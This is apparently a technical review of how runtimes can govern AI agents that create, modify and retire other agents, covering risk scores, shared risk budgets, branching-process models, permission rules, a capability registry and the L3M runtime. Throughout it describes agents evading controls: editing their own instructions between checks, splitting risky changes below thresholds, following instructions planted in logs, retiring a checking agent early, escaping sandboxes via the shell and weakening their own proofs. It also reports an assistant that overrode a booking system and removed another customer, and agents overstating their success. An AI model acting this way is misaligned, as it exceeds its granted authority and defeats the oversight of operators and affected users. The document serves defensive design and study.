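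Automatic checks help, but an agent can change itself between them. Kaptein and colleagues compare the agent's definition with the registered version at the start of a task, so an agent that edits itself halfway through can finish under its old score. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's recommended settings, the runtime checks the prompts of Tier 1 agents at every call but those of Tier 3 agents only once a week, so an agent with a low score could rewrite its instructions and keep that score for days.

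MI9 is supposed to update an agent's index during use. In one example, a customer support agent starts rewriting refund policies in live chats and its index changes to 0.71. The example is presumably only illustrative, because whole-number scores can't produce 0.71 (25 points give 0.69 and 26 give 0.72). Wang and colleagues don't explain how the runtime would rescore twelve criteria mid-chat. It would be better to rescore before the runtime allows a change, based on what the agent would be like afterwards. Rescoring this way is easy for a new tool or credential but much harder for a new paragraph of instructions.

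None of these schemes has yet been shown to give higher scores to the agents or requests that cause more harm in practice. Liu and colleagues give illustrative scores for typical agents. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the scores in the software they describe indicate how serious a concern is but don't yet work as probabilities. To check that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation, somebody would need many past requests with that score and a reliable judgement of whether each led to a violation. If the runtime blocks such requests, nobody can observe what they would have done, so it would have to let some run in a sandbox.

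### Is a rough ranking enough?

Defenders of scoring can reply that a runtime doesn't need accurate probabilities, because it only has to sort requests into those it can allow, those a person should see and those it should refuse. OWASP tells users to rely on severity bands and ignore decimal differences within a band. *AIRGuard* (2026) uses only labels such as low, ambiguous and high risk.

In AIRGuard, a label can make enforcement stricter but can never permit an action that the task or policy doesn't already cover. If the runtime wrongly labels the early retirement of the checking child as low risk, the parent still can't retire it without permission to retire agents. A wrong label remains dangerous when the parent has permission for the action. If the runtime can't decide on a label, it escalates the request.

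An agent's rough tier can also depend little on the exact weights. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory of 17 agents, the weight on impact and autonomy is 0.6. Every agent stays in the same tier if that weight is set anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, as long as the tier boundaries stay at the same percentages of the maximum score. However, the researchers invented these agents, and real ones may not fall into such distinct groups.

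A ranking is of little use if it puts nearly everything near the top. ARC puts four of its seven typical kinds of agent in the highest-risk tier and the other three in the middle. Liu and colleagues accept that people may find this too restrictive, but argue that no number of safe properties should offset one dangerous property, and that early warnings help developers build better products. This is a good argument for reviewing an agent carefully before deployment, but a weaker one for requests at run time, because a person who has to approve hundreds of them may stop reading them.

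The reply is most convincing when the score describes what a request would change. Without calculating a numerical score, a runtime could let an agent create a helper that has no credentials, send edits to an agent's instructions to a person for review, and refuse to deactivate a checking agent before it gives its verdict. A score would then be useful mainly for requests between these clear cases, such as one to create a helper that needs one outside connection. The section on permission rules describes how the reversibility of an action can decide who reviews it.

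An agent that learns where the threshold lies might split one risky change into several small ones. Kaptein and colleagues consider this unlikely with current agents but possible for an agent that has long-term memory and can see its own scores. Even if no agent does this deliberately, small risks add up when a runtime judges each request separately, which is the reason to give a whole tree of agents a shared risk budget.

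## How can risk be limited when agents keep multiplying?

Suppose a runtime approves any action with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. If ten agents each take one action at that limit, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one action causes serious harm is about 1%. With 1,000 agents, it is about 63%.

The operator can't solve this by dividing a 1% allowance into tighter limits for each agent unless they know in advance how many agents there will be. That number can depend on what the agents find as they work. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes agents that decide how many children to start, and those children can start more. In the design in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every child has the same tools as its parent and the same ability to create agents.

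### Charging for the right to act

Wang's scheme, Progressive Risk Vesting, gives the whole tree of agents one risk budget and draws on it only when an agent receives the right to do something irreversible. The scheme depends on the difference between delegating work and delegating the right to act. Every agent working on the task uses up computing time, but only those with real authority use up the risk budget, so there are in effect two trees.

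A new child starts in a sandbox, where outside controls make the harm in question impossible. It can reason, read the data for its task and start more sandboxed children, all at no charge. When a branch wants to do something with outside effects, such as deploying a patch, it sends a request to a part of the runtime called the governor, which then:

1. fixes the details of the request (who is asking, which agents it descends from, and the exact action and scope), so that nobody can change them later
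2. refuses the request, or asks a person to narrow it, if it breaks a fixed rule
3. sets a charge, which is an upper limit on the probability that the action causes the harm
4. refuses the request, or asks for a narrower one, if the charge is more than what remains of the budget
5. otherwise deducts the charge and authorizes one execution, in a single indivisible step

A refused request uses none of the budget, but the governor doesn't return the charge once an action has gone ahead, and each retry is a new request with a new charge. An agent can't set its own charge. A request that a person approves is still subject to the budget, because it goes through the same steps again.

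The table applies this to the payment example, with a budget of 0.01 and invented charges.

| Request | Charge | Budget left before | Decision | Budget left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | 0.002 | 0.010 | Allow | 0.008 |
| Change the payment database | 0.005 | 0.008 | Allow | 0.003 |
| Deploy the patch to eight servers | 0.004 | 0.003 | Refuse | 0.003 |

The governor has to refuse the third request because it would bring the total to 0.011. The child could ask for something smaller, such as deploying to one server, if that would add at most 0.003. The order of the requests also matters. If the deployment request had come second, the governor would have allowed it and refused the database change, regardless of which was more useful.

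Wang suggests handling this by putting a price on risk. If the price is 1,000 points per unit of risk, an action with a charge of 0.005 is worth approving only if its value exceeds its computing cost by at least 5 points. To calculate the price, the operator needs to know what kinds of agents there will be, how useful each kind is and how many children it creates on average. This is hard to know because these agents are used when nobody could plan the job in advance.

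A simpler scheme would charge for each child when the parent creates it. Wang compared this with charging at activation in 200,000 simulated tasks, using half to choose the best number of children and half to measure the results. Each child produced a candidate solution with a hidden quality between 0 and 1, and the parent activated the child whose solution scored best on an imperfect test. The budget was 0.05 and each charge was 0.01, so charging at creation allowed only five children. Charging at activation allowed any number, and 14 was best. After a small deduction for the computation used, average quality was 0.697 with five children and 0.737 with 14, a gain of about 6%.

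The gain follows from the set-up, because the simulation gave no refund for discarded children and counted computing separately. The simulation also included no language models or harmful events. It does illustrate a real drawback of charging for every child, since the parent then has fewer solutions to choose from.

### Why the total stays within the budget

Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes the harm, aᵢ its charge and δ the whole budget. The governor has to meet two conditions:

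- P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval i) ≤ aᵢ
- a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ in every run

Wang proves that the probability of any approved action ever causing the harm is then at most δ. The proof has three steps:

1. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality.
2. P(Hᵢ) is the average of the probabilities in the first condition over all the histories that could have led to approval i. It is therefore at most the average value of aᵢ, written E[aᵢ].
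3. The sum of these averages equals the average of the sum, and the sum never exceeds δ.

In symbols,

P(H₁ or H₂ or …) ≤ ΣP(Hᵢ) ≤ E[Σaᵢ] ≤ δ

This is true for any finite number of approvals, so it is also true for an endless series. The proof doesn't assume that the harms are independent, that the tree has a maximum depth or that anyone planned its shape.

Engineers have used the union bound this way before. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes dividing a plan's total allowed risk among its constraints, as if risk were a resource. Those constraints exist before the risk is divided, whereas agents produce their requests as they go.

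The governor has to check the balance and deduct the charge in one step, or two agents could both see 0.003 remaining and both use it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this kind of mistake with money. Agents sharing a counter overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and never with one.

A parent can also divide its budget among its children, provided that their shares plus what it uses itself don't exceed what it holds. This avoids a central counter but wastes some of the budget. If two children each receive 0.005 and the first uses 0.002, it has 0.003 left and can't make a request that needs 0.004, even though the tree as a whole still has 0.008.

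The guarantee covers one task. An operator who runs 100 independent tasks, each with a budget of 0.01, may face up to a 63% chance of at least one harm. To limit the risk over a year, the operator needs a yearly budget that each task draws on.

### Why an average estimate can fail

The first condition requires the charge to be valid given everything that led the parent to choose this branch, so a monitor that is correct on average can still fail it. In Wang's counterexample, half of all branches are harmless and the other half each have a 2r chance of causing harm. A monitor that reports r for every branch is correct on average. But if the parent can tell which branches are harmful and sends only those for approval, the true risk of each request is 2r.

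With r = 0.002, the governor would approve five requests and count its budget of 0.01 as fully used, but the true probabilities would add up to 0.02.

A parent could easily select this way without bad intent. In the payment example, simple faults might need only a change to a test file, while difficult ones need production access. The requests that reach the governor would then come mostly from difficult repairs, and a failure rate measured across all repairs would understate how often these fail. In a deep tree, this selection can happen again at each level.

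### When authority reproduces

The theorem limits total risk but doesn't tell an operator how quickly authority will spread through a tree. For that, Wang uses a branching process, the kind of model that describes whether a family name dies out. Suppose each agent with authority creates m sandboxed children on average, and each child receives authority with probability s. The authority reproduction number is then

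R = m × s

which is the average number of authority-holding children per authority-holding agent. An agent can have many children and still have a low R. With three children on average, R stays below 1 if fewer than a third of them receive authority.

In the model, each agent with authority also has an independent chance p of causing harm. Let h be the probability that nothing in the whole tree causes harm. This requires the first agent to be harmless and the subtree under each of its authority-holding children to be harmless too. If the number of such children follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, then

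h = (1 − p) × e^(−R(1 − h))

The answer is the largest solution between 0 and 1, and the total risk is 1 − h.

| R | Total risk when p is small | With p = 0.001 | As p approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | p/(1 − R) | About 0.002 | Falls in proportion to p |
| 1 | √(2p) | About 0.045 | Falls in proportion to √p |
| 2 | Close to the chance that the tree never dies out | About 0.80 | Stays near 0.80 |

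At R = 0.5, the tree contains two authority-holding agents on average, so the risk is about twice that of a single agent. At R = 1, every tree eventually dies out, but some become very large first. Making each agent 100 times safer then makes the tree only ten times safer. At R = 2, the tree has an 80% chance of growing forever, and in an endless tree, even a tiny chance of harm per agent makes harm certain eventually.

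Wang's other numerical study solved the equation for many combinations of m and s. With p = 0.005, the total risk was 1.23% at R = 0.6, 9.68% at R = 1 and 51.86% at R = 1.4. With p reduced to 0.00001, the risk fell to 0.0025% at R = 0.6 but was still 51.10% at R = 1.4. These figures are calculations from the model, not measurements of agents.

The floor of 0.80 applies only if the tree can grow forever, which no real tree can. For R = 2 and p = 0.001, the same model gives a total risk of about 6% if the tree stops five levels below the root and about 62% if it stops at ten.

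*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the approval of new agents. In one simulation, each agent asked to create eight others, and the runtime approved requests at random. When it approved about 11% of requests, an average of 0.9 children per agent, the population never reached 100,000. When it approved only about 14%, an average of 1.1, the population reached 100,000 in 21% of runs. An operator who approves whatever looks reasonable probably doesn't know whether the average is above or below one child per agent.

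Takashita recommends capping the total number of activations when the average is above 1. A cap of 4,096 necessarily kept every simulated population below 100,000. Wang's budget is a similar cap, but it counts only agents that receive authority.

Planners can combine the two parts of Wang's analysis. If every authority-holding agent adds the same charge r, the expected total is r/(1 − R), which stays within the budget δ when R ≤ 1 − r/δ. With a budget of 0.01 and a charge of 0.002, R can be at most 0.8. The governor still has to keep the running total, because a particular tree can grow much larger than average.

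### Does the sandbox hold, and is the list of harms complete?

The scheme counts sandboxed children as adding no risk because it assumes that they can't cause the harm. Takashita examined the tools in one coding agent's session and sorted their effects into ten types, such as writing files and reaching the network. For each type, he removed every tool that could produce the effect, except the command-line shell. In five of the ten cases, the agent could still produce it through the shell. The result comes from a single session in which the agent itself classified the tools, but it suggests that removing tools by name is a poor way to build a sandbox.

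Even a small chance of escape matters when sandboxed children don't count against the risk budget. If each child has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping and causing the harm, 1,000 of them create a risk of about 1%, which is as large as the whole budget in the payment example. An operator who isn't sure of the sandbox could count a small amount of risk against the budget for each child.

The list of harms also has to be complete. If an operator lists only double charges to customers, an agent could email all the customer records to a stranger without using any of the budget. Wang lets the operator decide what to list, and notes that if reading sensitive data counts as a harm in itself, each such read must be deducted from the budget.

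The charge for a lifecycle operation also has to cover its later consequences. A lasting permission needs a charge for everything the agent might do with it. The payment-queue agent, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action on each call, would need a charge of about 0.45 for a 30-night permission. Editing the instructions of an agent that already has authority should count as a new activation, because the old charge applied to the old instructions. Retiring the checking child doesn't bill any customer twice, but it makes each later deployment riskier, so the governor should raise the charges for those deployments.

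### What if agents fail together?

Unlike the theorem, the branching model doesn't allow for agents that fail together. In forecasting experiments from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model shared so many mistakes that they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this, because they still choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

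Shared failures can create a minimum risk that making individual agents safer doesn't reduce. Suppose a tool that every agent uses has a 0.3% chance of containing a defect that would certainly cause harm. At R = 0.5 and p = 0.001, this raises the total risk from about 0.2% to about 0.5%, and the total can't fall below 0.3% however small p becomes. Wang therefore treats the reproduction number as a diagnostic, not as a description of real agent trees.

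The budget stays valid in such cases but can be stricter than necessary. If five actions all depend on that tool, the governor may count the same 0.003 risk five times, for a total of 0.015.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Wang assumes valid charges exist but doesn't show how to obtain them. A learned monitor's score alone isn't enough, and the agent's own estimate is worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks.

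Training makes an agent's estimates of its own success more accurate, but not nearly accurate enough for this purpose. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training reduced the average gap between a small model's stated confidence and its actual success rate from about 45 percentage points to about 15 on a web-shopping test. The remaining gap is still much larger than the charges in the payment example, which are fractions of one percentage point. Both studies also measured ordinary success and failure. Serious harm is rarer, so there are fewer cases to learn from.

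Testing could determine how much risk to assign to a routine action. About 1,500 independent harm-free trials would show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 0.002 per trial. The trials would have to resemble the requests that agents send for approval, including how those requests are selected. That seems possible for deploying to one server with an automatic rollback, but not for a request that nobody has seen before. Past trials also provide little evidence about the risk from an attacker who has planted a new instruction.

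### Limits on depth, number and money

Several products already limit the depth and number of agents. These limits don't require probability estimates, but they treat an agent that reads logs the same as one with a deployment key. The earlier example of five children per agent and five levels allowed 3,905 descendants. If each took one action with a 0.001 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm would be about 98%. To guarantee a total risk of at most 0.01 using the union bound, each action's risk would have to be below about 2.6 in a million. A stricter limit on the number of agents would reduce the risk, but it would also block harmless agents.

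Budgets of money or computing time are easier to measure. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) mentions a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Under the paper's scheme, the budgets that a parent agent gives its children can't add up to more than its own, and this rule held in all 50 trials. The runtime in *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not lend a child more computing budget than its parent has left. One agent in the *Agent Contracts* trials still used 56,000 tokens, against an allowance of 40,000, before the runtime stopped it, because the runtime gets a call's token count only after the call ends.

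A limit controls only the quantity it counts. Khan, who collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, found that in one test, limits on the number of steps let spending reach almost 14 times the intended amount. A spending limit doesn't control harm, since a deployment that charges every customer twice may cost only a few cents in tokens. A system with a risk budget still needs a spending limit, because sandboxed child agents use none of the risk budget and could otherwise run up an unlimited bill.

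Another advantage of budgeting money rather than risk is that a bill eventually corrects a wrong estimate. If a deployment with a risk charge of 0.002 goes well, nobody learns whether the right charge was 0.002 or 0.02.

Until there are reliable risk estimates for individual actions, a runtime could cap the number of irreversible actions in each task. A cap of five is equivalent to a risk budget of 0.01 from which each irreversible action deducts 0.002. It requires only one estimate, for the riskiest action the runtime allows. If that action's true risk is 0.006, the total risk is still at most 0.03, however many agents the tree contains.

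## Which permission rules stop authority from growing?

Permission rules determine which agents may hold a permission and who may give it to them, whereas a risk budget limits the total harm that a tree of agents may do. The rules can be applied without estimating how likely harm is. Six of them recur in research and official guidance. Each blocks a different route to privilege escalation, in which an agent gains authority without getting it from someone entitled to give it.

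### Six rules and the failures they prevent

Attenuation is the rule that a child agent may have only permissions that its parent has. It stops a parent that can't deploy from creating a child that can, and it keeps every descendant's permissions within the root agent's, however many agents the tree contains. The check has to cover everything the child ends up with, including any key that comes with a saved definition.

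A drawback of the rule is that a parent must hold every permission that any of its descendants will need, so the root agent ends up with all of them. In the payment example, the root agent also reads all the reports, including those that quote the error log.

A single permission to "manage agents" is too coarse. The payment parent needs to create and deactivate log readers, but if one permission covers every operation on every agent, the parent can also modify the checking child, or deactivate it before it gives a verdict. A runtime can prevent this by using separate permissions for creation, modification and deactivation, and recording which agents each one applies to.

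No agent should be able to grant itself permissions. Attenuation can't prevent this, because it compares a child's permissions with its parent's, and a self-grant involves no child. The runtime also has to store the agent's permissions where none of the agent's tools can write, or the agent could give itself more with an ordinary file edit.

Permissions also need to be checked again at each privileged step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies, describes a scenario in which a customer support system checks permissions only at startup. Because the system keeps using those saved decisions, an attacker who takes over its scheduling component reaches account functions that should have required a new check, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

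Surapani and colleagues propose that the runtime check two records at every tool call, one of who delegated the authority and one of where the text that prompted the action came from. If the parent agent asks to deploy because of a sentence in the customer name field, a check of the delegation record alone would allow the request, but the runtime can refuse it because of where the text came from.

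An approval should lapse when someone changes the thing approved. Otherwise a person can approve one patch and the agent can deploy another.

The agent that proposes an action shouldn't also approve it, since an agent following a planted instruction would approve its own request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that direct, read and act. They recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents offers less protection if they all run the same model and share its mistakes.

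### A registry with fixed entries

Cai and colleagues combine several of these rules in what they call an Agent Capability Registry. When a parent creates a child *b*, it registers two lists. One, κ(b), contains the operations that *b* may perform on other agents, such as creating or stopping them. The other, φ(b), contains the tools and services that *b* may use, and it must match the child's role:

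φ(b) = τ(ρ(b))

A parent agent can't register a child with permissions that the parent itself lacks. This rule stops a parent from gaining access by creating a child with a more powerful role, which the basic model allowed. If the child's role includes a tool that the parent lacks, the role requires the tool but the rule forbids granting it, so the registry presumably has to refuse the child.

From then on, a separate part of the runtime intercepts every call and permits only those on the relevant list. In the test where a child ran a disguised program, the child's list would not have included the command line, so the first command would have failed. Cai and colleagues reason that the restriction holds whatever the model has read, because the check doesn't use the model.

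Neither list can change after registration. The runtime therefore has no function for changing permissions that an attacker could misuse, and the guarantee that every child stays within φ(b) can't weaken over time. The guarantee doesn't cover the main agent, which has no parent to register it.

Taken literally, fixed lists cause a problem even for the paper's own termination rule, which lets an agent stop only its own children. The runtime registers the checking child before that child creates the test runner, so the child's list can't name the test runner. The registry can instead record a general right to stop children and check parentage at the time of the call, which the paper's enforcement rule allows.

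Fixed permissions have other drawbacks. Suppose the patch-writing child needs to read the database's structure halfway through its task. The parent has to replace it with a new child, which either starts without the first one's findings or inherits its memory, including any planted text. A developer who knows that nobody can add permissions later will also be tempted to grant too many at the start.

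The registry can't remove permissions from an existing agent either. An operator who suspects that a child is following a planted instruction can only stop it, because the operator can't cut off its network access and let it finish. Letting permissions shrink but never grow would fix this and keep the guarantee, provided that the runtime also shrinks the permissions of the child's descendants.

### L3M: creating, funding and retiring agents

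The most detailed attempt to build such rules into a working runtime is L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon described in a paper dated 30 September 2026. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. L3M keeps each agent's work, messages and grant in Git, which programmers use to track versions of code. A person writes the root agent's grant.

When an agent starts, the runtime reads its grant and creates a token for each permission. For example, the file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the network token lists the addresses it may reach. Every operation that affects the outside world requires a token as an input. An agent without a network token is never shown a network tool. Planted text can change which operations the model requests, but it can't create the tokens they require.

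The right to create agents has three levels:

| Level | What the agent may create |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Drive | Children that the runtime retires as soon as the call that started them returns |
| Persist | Children that can stay on after the call |

The "drive" permission would be enough for a parent agent that only needs another agent to read a log. An agent that sets up a nightly check of the payment queue would need the "persist" permission.

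A parent agent's request to create a child includes the grant of permissions the child should have. The runtime rereads the parent's own grant and refuses the request if the child's would be wider in any respect. Refusing seems better than trimming the child's grant to fit, because a child with a trimmed grant might start work and fail later for a reason its parent can't see.

Parents also lend their children "fuel", which is measured in calls to the model. Suppose the payment parent has a limit of 100 calls and has used 20. It lends 30 to the patch-writing child and 25 to the checking child. That leaves 25, so the runtime would refuse a loan of 40 to a third child. When a child retires, the parent gets the loan back.

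Retiring an agent deletes its working folder and its grant, so nothing can run as that agent again. The runtime keeps the agent's log for investigators. If the agent has children, the runtime retires the whole subtree, starting with the deepest agents. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that retirement can't recall a key the agent has already copied and sent elsewhere.

L3M restricts modification less than the registry does. Each agent has its own copy of its instructions and may rewrite it freely. It can't edit another agent's copy, so the patch-writing child couldn't add a line to the checking child's instructions. By default, the patch-writing child couldn't message the checking child either, because agents can message only their ancestors and descendants. New agents copy their instructions from a shared version of their role, which only a person can change. An ancestor can widen a running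 agent's grant, up to the limits of the ancestor's own grant.

### Programs that an agent writes for itself

Agents that write code can give themselves new tools, such as the helper function for sending email that Kaptein and colleagues worried about. L3M lets an agent do this without gaining authority. The agent writes a small Lean program, and at the next start the runtime makes three checks before it offers the program as a tool:

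1. The program must have a restricted form and use only approved building blocks, none of which can create a token.
2. It must declare the kinds of effect it has, such as reading files or using the network. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network use fails Lean's type check.
3. The agent must already hold tokens for everything the program declares.

The email helper would fail the second check if it hid its use of the network, and the third if the agent had no network token. A program that counts unfinished tasks in a folder would pass all three, because every agent may read its own files. Programs can create children too, but their requests go through the same check as any other request for a child.

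These checks wouldn't have prevented the accidents with self-built tools in the misevolution tests, because those agents stayed within permissions they already had.

### Review according to what can be undone

In L3M, whether a call needs review depends on the tool's effects. Reading changes nothing, so it needs no review. Editing a file needs none either, because the runtime saves the old contents first and can restore them. A shell command can't be undone in general, so a reviewer sees every one under the default settings.

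However, an irreversible call doesn't need review if a token limits its reach, because a person approved that reach when writing the grant. Eisenach and colleagues call a tool "tame" if its effects are either reversible or limited in this way. Fetching a page from a listed site and pushing code to a listed server are both tame.

Requests to create, start or stop children also go through without review by default. The payment parent could therefore stop the checking child before it gives its verdict. The token would not prevent this, because it only restricts the parent to its own part of the tree, which includes the checking child.

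When a call needs review, a second model with no tools reads the call and the agent's reason for it. The reviewer labels the call "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a tame way of doing the same work. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the call or defend it. If the two still disagree after another round, the runtime refers the call to a person or, in an unattended session, refuses it by default. The runtime treats the call as wild if it can't reach the reviewer or the reviewer gives no clear verdict.

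L3M ties approval of build instructions to their exact contents. A person approves a file, the runtime stores a hash of it, and any later edit cancels the approval. The same method would suit the payment patch.

### The request to deploy

Suppose the checking child has passed the patch, and the patch-writing child, which has no right to deploy, wants it in production. Under L3M's rules, several routes are closed:

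| What the patch-writing child tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deploy the patch itself | It has no token for this, so it has no tool |
| Write a program that deploys | The runtime doesn't offer the program, because the child lacks the token |
| Create a child with the right to deploy | The runtime refuses, because the grant would be wider than its own |
| Give itself the right | No agent can write its own grant |
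| Ask the parent | The parent can deploy, pass on the right or say no |

Only the last route can succeed, and it goes through the parent, which holds the authority. This is an improvement because there is now only one decision to protect. But the parent makes that decision after reading a message from a child that has read the error log. If the message contains a planted instruction and the parent follows it, the patch goes live without breaking the attenuation rule.

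L3M sends the deployment to the reviewer if it runs a container step with network access, but treats it as tame and allows it without review if it pushes code to a server named in the parent's token. Either method could charge every customer twice. An operator can set L3M to review every call, or leave the production server out of every agent's grant and deploy the approved patch personally.

### What the proofs cover

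Lean's kernel, a small program that verifies each step of a proof, has checked L3M's main theorems. These theorems apply to the code that runs rather than to a simplified model of it, but each has limits.

| What the theorem establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A new child's grant is no wider than its parent's, and no agent grants to itself | Anything a person grants later |
| Every descendant's grant lies within the root's, with an allowance for each ancestor's own branches and messages | A descendant may hold more than its own parent |
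| After a round of loans, the children's limits and the parent's remaining fuel don't exceed the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| An admitted program directly names only approved building blocks | What those blocks use in turn, and what the program does while Lean loads it |
| A call that is neither reversible nor limited by a token always gets a review | Other settings, and whether the reviewer is right |
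| Undoing an edit restores the old file | Whether Git returns what it stored |

The allowance in the second row is necessary because a child receives access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The simpler claim that every grant lies within the root's is therefore false, and Eisenach and colleagues give a counterexample.

The same row also means that an agent can end up giving orders to one with more authority. Suppose the checking child can only run tests, and it creates a test runner. The root can later give the test runner the right to deploy, because the runtime compares the new grant only with the permissions of the agent issuing it, here the root. The checking child still can't deploy, but it can tell the test runner to do so, which is another case of the confused deputy. A stricter runtime would compare each change with the permissions of every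 agent on the path from the root.

All of this assumes that other software works, including Lean, the Linux kernel, Git and a few small C programs. Eisenach and colleagues state that they have no theorem about the safety of a whole session. The argument does not cover agents that are permitted unrestricted shell access.

An agent working on L3M's own code could also change the proofs. A change that breaks a theorem won't compile, but one that replaces the theorem with a weaker one will. The proposed safeguard is to have someone other than the agent making the changes hold the specification and the tests.

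### What the rules cost in finished work

Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 performed the tasks in every configuration, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reviewer.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks off | 59.5% | 4.4 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.7 million |
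| L3M with a shell, reviewed, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% | 12.1 million |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, unresolved disputes refused | 43.2% | 12.8 million |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 7.7 million |
| The same, without programs the agent writes | 24.3% | 6.2 million |

The paper's conclusion that tame tools can do about two thirds of what a shell can is true of tasks solved at least once. However, the number of successful attempts fell from 34 with a shell to 18 with tame tools, a drop of nearly half. An operator who needs work finished reliably should probably go by the lower figure. The gain from programs that agents write for themselves was a single task, so it could easily be chance.

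L3M with a shell could run commands without review, so the gap between it and Claude Code doesn't measure how much the permission rules reduce performance. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to prompts and tool descriptions that they haven't tuned.

Review didn't noticeably change how many tasks the agents solved, but it increased model calls per attempt by about 85% and tokens by 50%. The median delay per reviewed call was 8.6 seconds. The agents switched to a tame tool in about 6% of reviewed calls and withdrew another 2%. Only 2.4% ended in a dispute that a person would have to settle.

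That last figure is the most encouraging one, but the reviewer initially labelled about a third of the calls wild, and when the agent defended a call, the reviewer accepted the defence about nine times in ten. On ordinary tasks the agent was probably right most of the time. An agent following a planted instruction would also write a defence, and a benchmark of ordinary tasks can't show how often the reviewer would accept it.

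### What official guidance recommends

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. It wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate, the American National Security Agency, and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the guidance, some agents can create others, and operators can't always see when this happens.

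Several of their recommendations resemble the six rules. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry that links it to a role. The organization should refuse access to any agent or key without an entry, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison would expose an agent started through a shell command or one that kept running after its parent stopped. A central policy check should authorize each action as it happens, and agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs.

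Under the guidance, organizations should also stop agents from "modifying their own privileges or initiating unapproved delegation" without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. This could mean that an agent may widen its own privileges as long as the change expires and is recorded, or that these conditions apply only to delegation and an agent may never modify its own privileges. The second reading is stricter and safer, and it fits the agencies' emphasis on least privilege.

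The table compares who controls each operation.

| Scheme | Creating or registering an agent | Changing an agent | Removing an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | The agent needs a registry entry, and delegation needs an expiry time and a record | Agents may not change their own privileges | An agent without a registry entry loses access |
| Capability registry | A parent with the right to create, within its own permissions | Nobody can change permissions after registration | Its direct parent, or a sibling with that parent's confirmation |
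| L3M | A parent with the right to create, within its own grant | The agent may edit its own instructions; an ancestor or a person may change its grant | An agent higher up the same line, or a person |

Commercial coding agents mostly start from a looser default, in which a child inherits its parent's permissions unless somebody restricts them.

The agencies are stricter than any of the technical schemes in advising organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or systems. Under that advice, the payment agent could repair a test copy, but a person would deploy the patch.

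All these rules also assume that somebody controls every agent in the tree. Reid and colleagues distinguish among systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the payment agent passes a task to an agent at the card processor, the payment agent's runtime can control what it sends, but it can't limit the permissions of the processor's agents or retire their children.

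### Tired reviewers and permitted harm

People stop paying attention when they are asked to approve everything. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a person who has approved the last 50 requests is poorly prepared to notice that the next one deactivates the child agent that does the checking. This is a reason to refuse clear violations automatically and ask people only about the few requests that change who holds authority.

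No rule about authority can prevent harm that an agent's permissions allow. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs, so it does, which could destroy evidence of an intrusion.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. It couldn't reverse what it had done. If its access covered bookings in general, attenuation and the ban on self-grants would have made no difference. Permission to change only the user's own bookings would have protected the other customer.

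Narrowing has limits too, because an agent that can't deploy anything can't finish the repair. L3M proposes protecting an agent that needs real authority by keeping untrusted text away from it. A program gives the text to a temporary child with an empty grant and asks it one question. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". In the payment example, the question might be whether the error log points to currency conversion. An attacker who planted a sentence in the text could still take over the child, but could change only which of the three words reaches the parent. The reply therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, as long as nothing else about it, such as its timing, carries a signal.

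The reverse arrangement limits leaks. One agent holds the customer records and has no network access. It sends questions to a second agent, which can use the network but can't see the records. If every question is exactly 200 bytes long, each can carry at most 1,600 bits of information about customers, however much the second agent sends out. This limit again holds only if there is no other channel between the two agents.

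Neither arrangement ensures that the child's answer is correct. Even without an attacker, the child could be wrong about currency conversion, and the parent could then approve a patch for the wrong fault. Permission to deploy to one server instead of eight, with automatic rollback, would at least limit how many customers that patch could charge twice.
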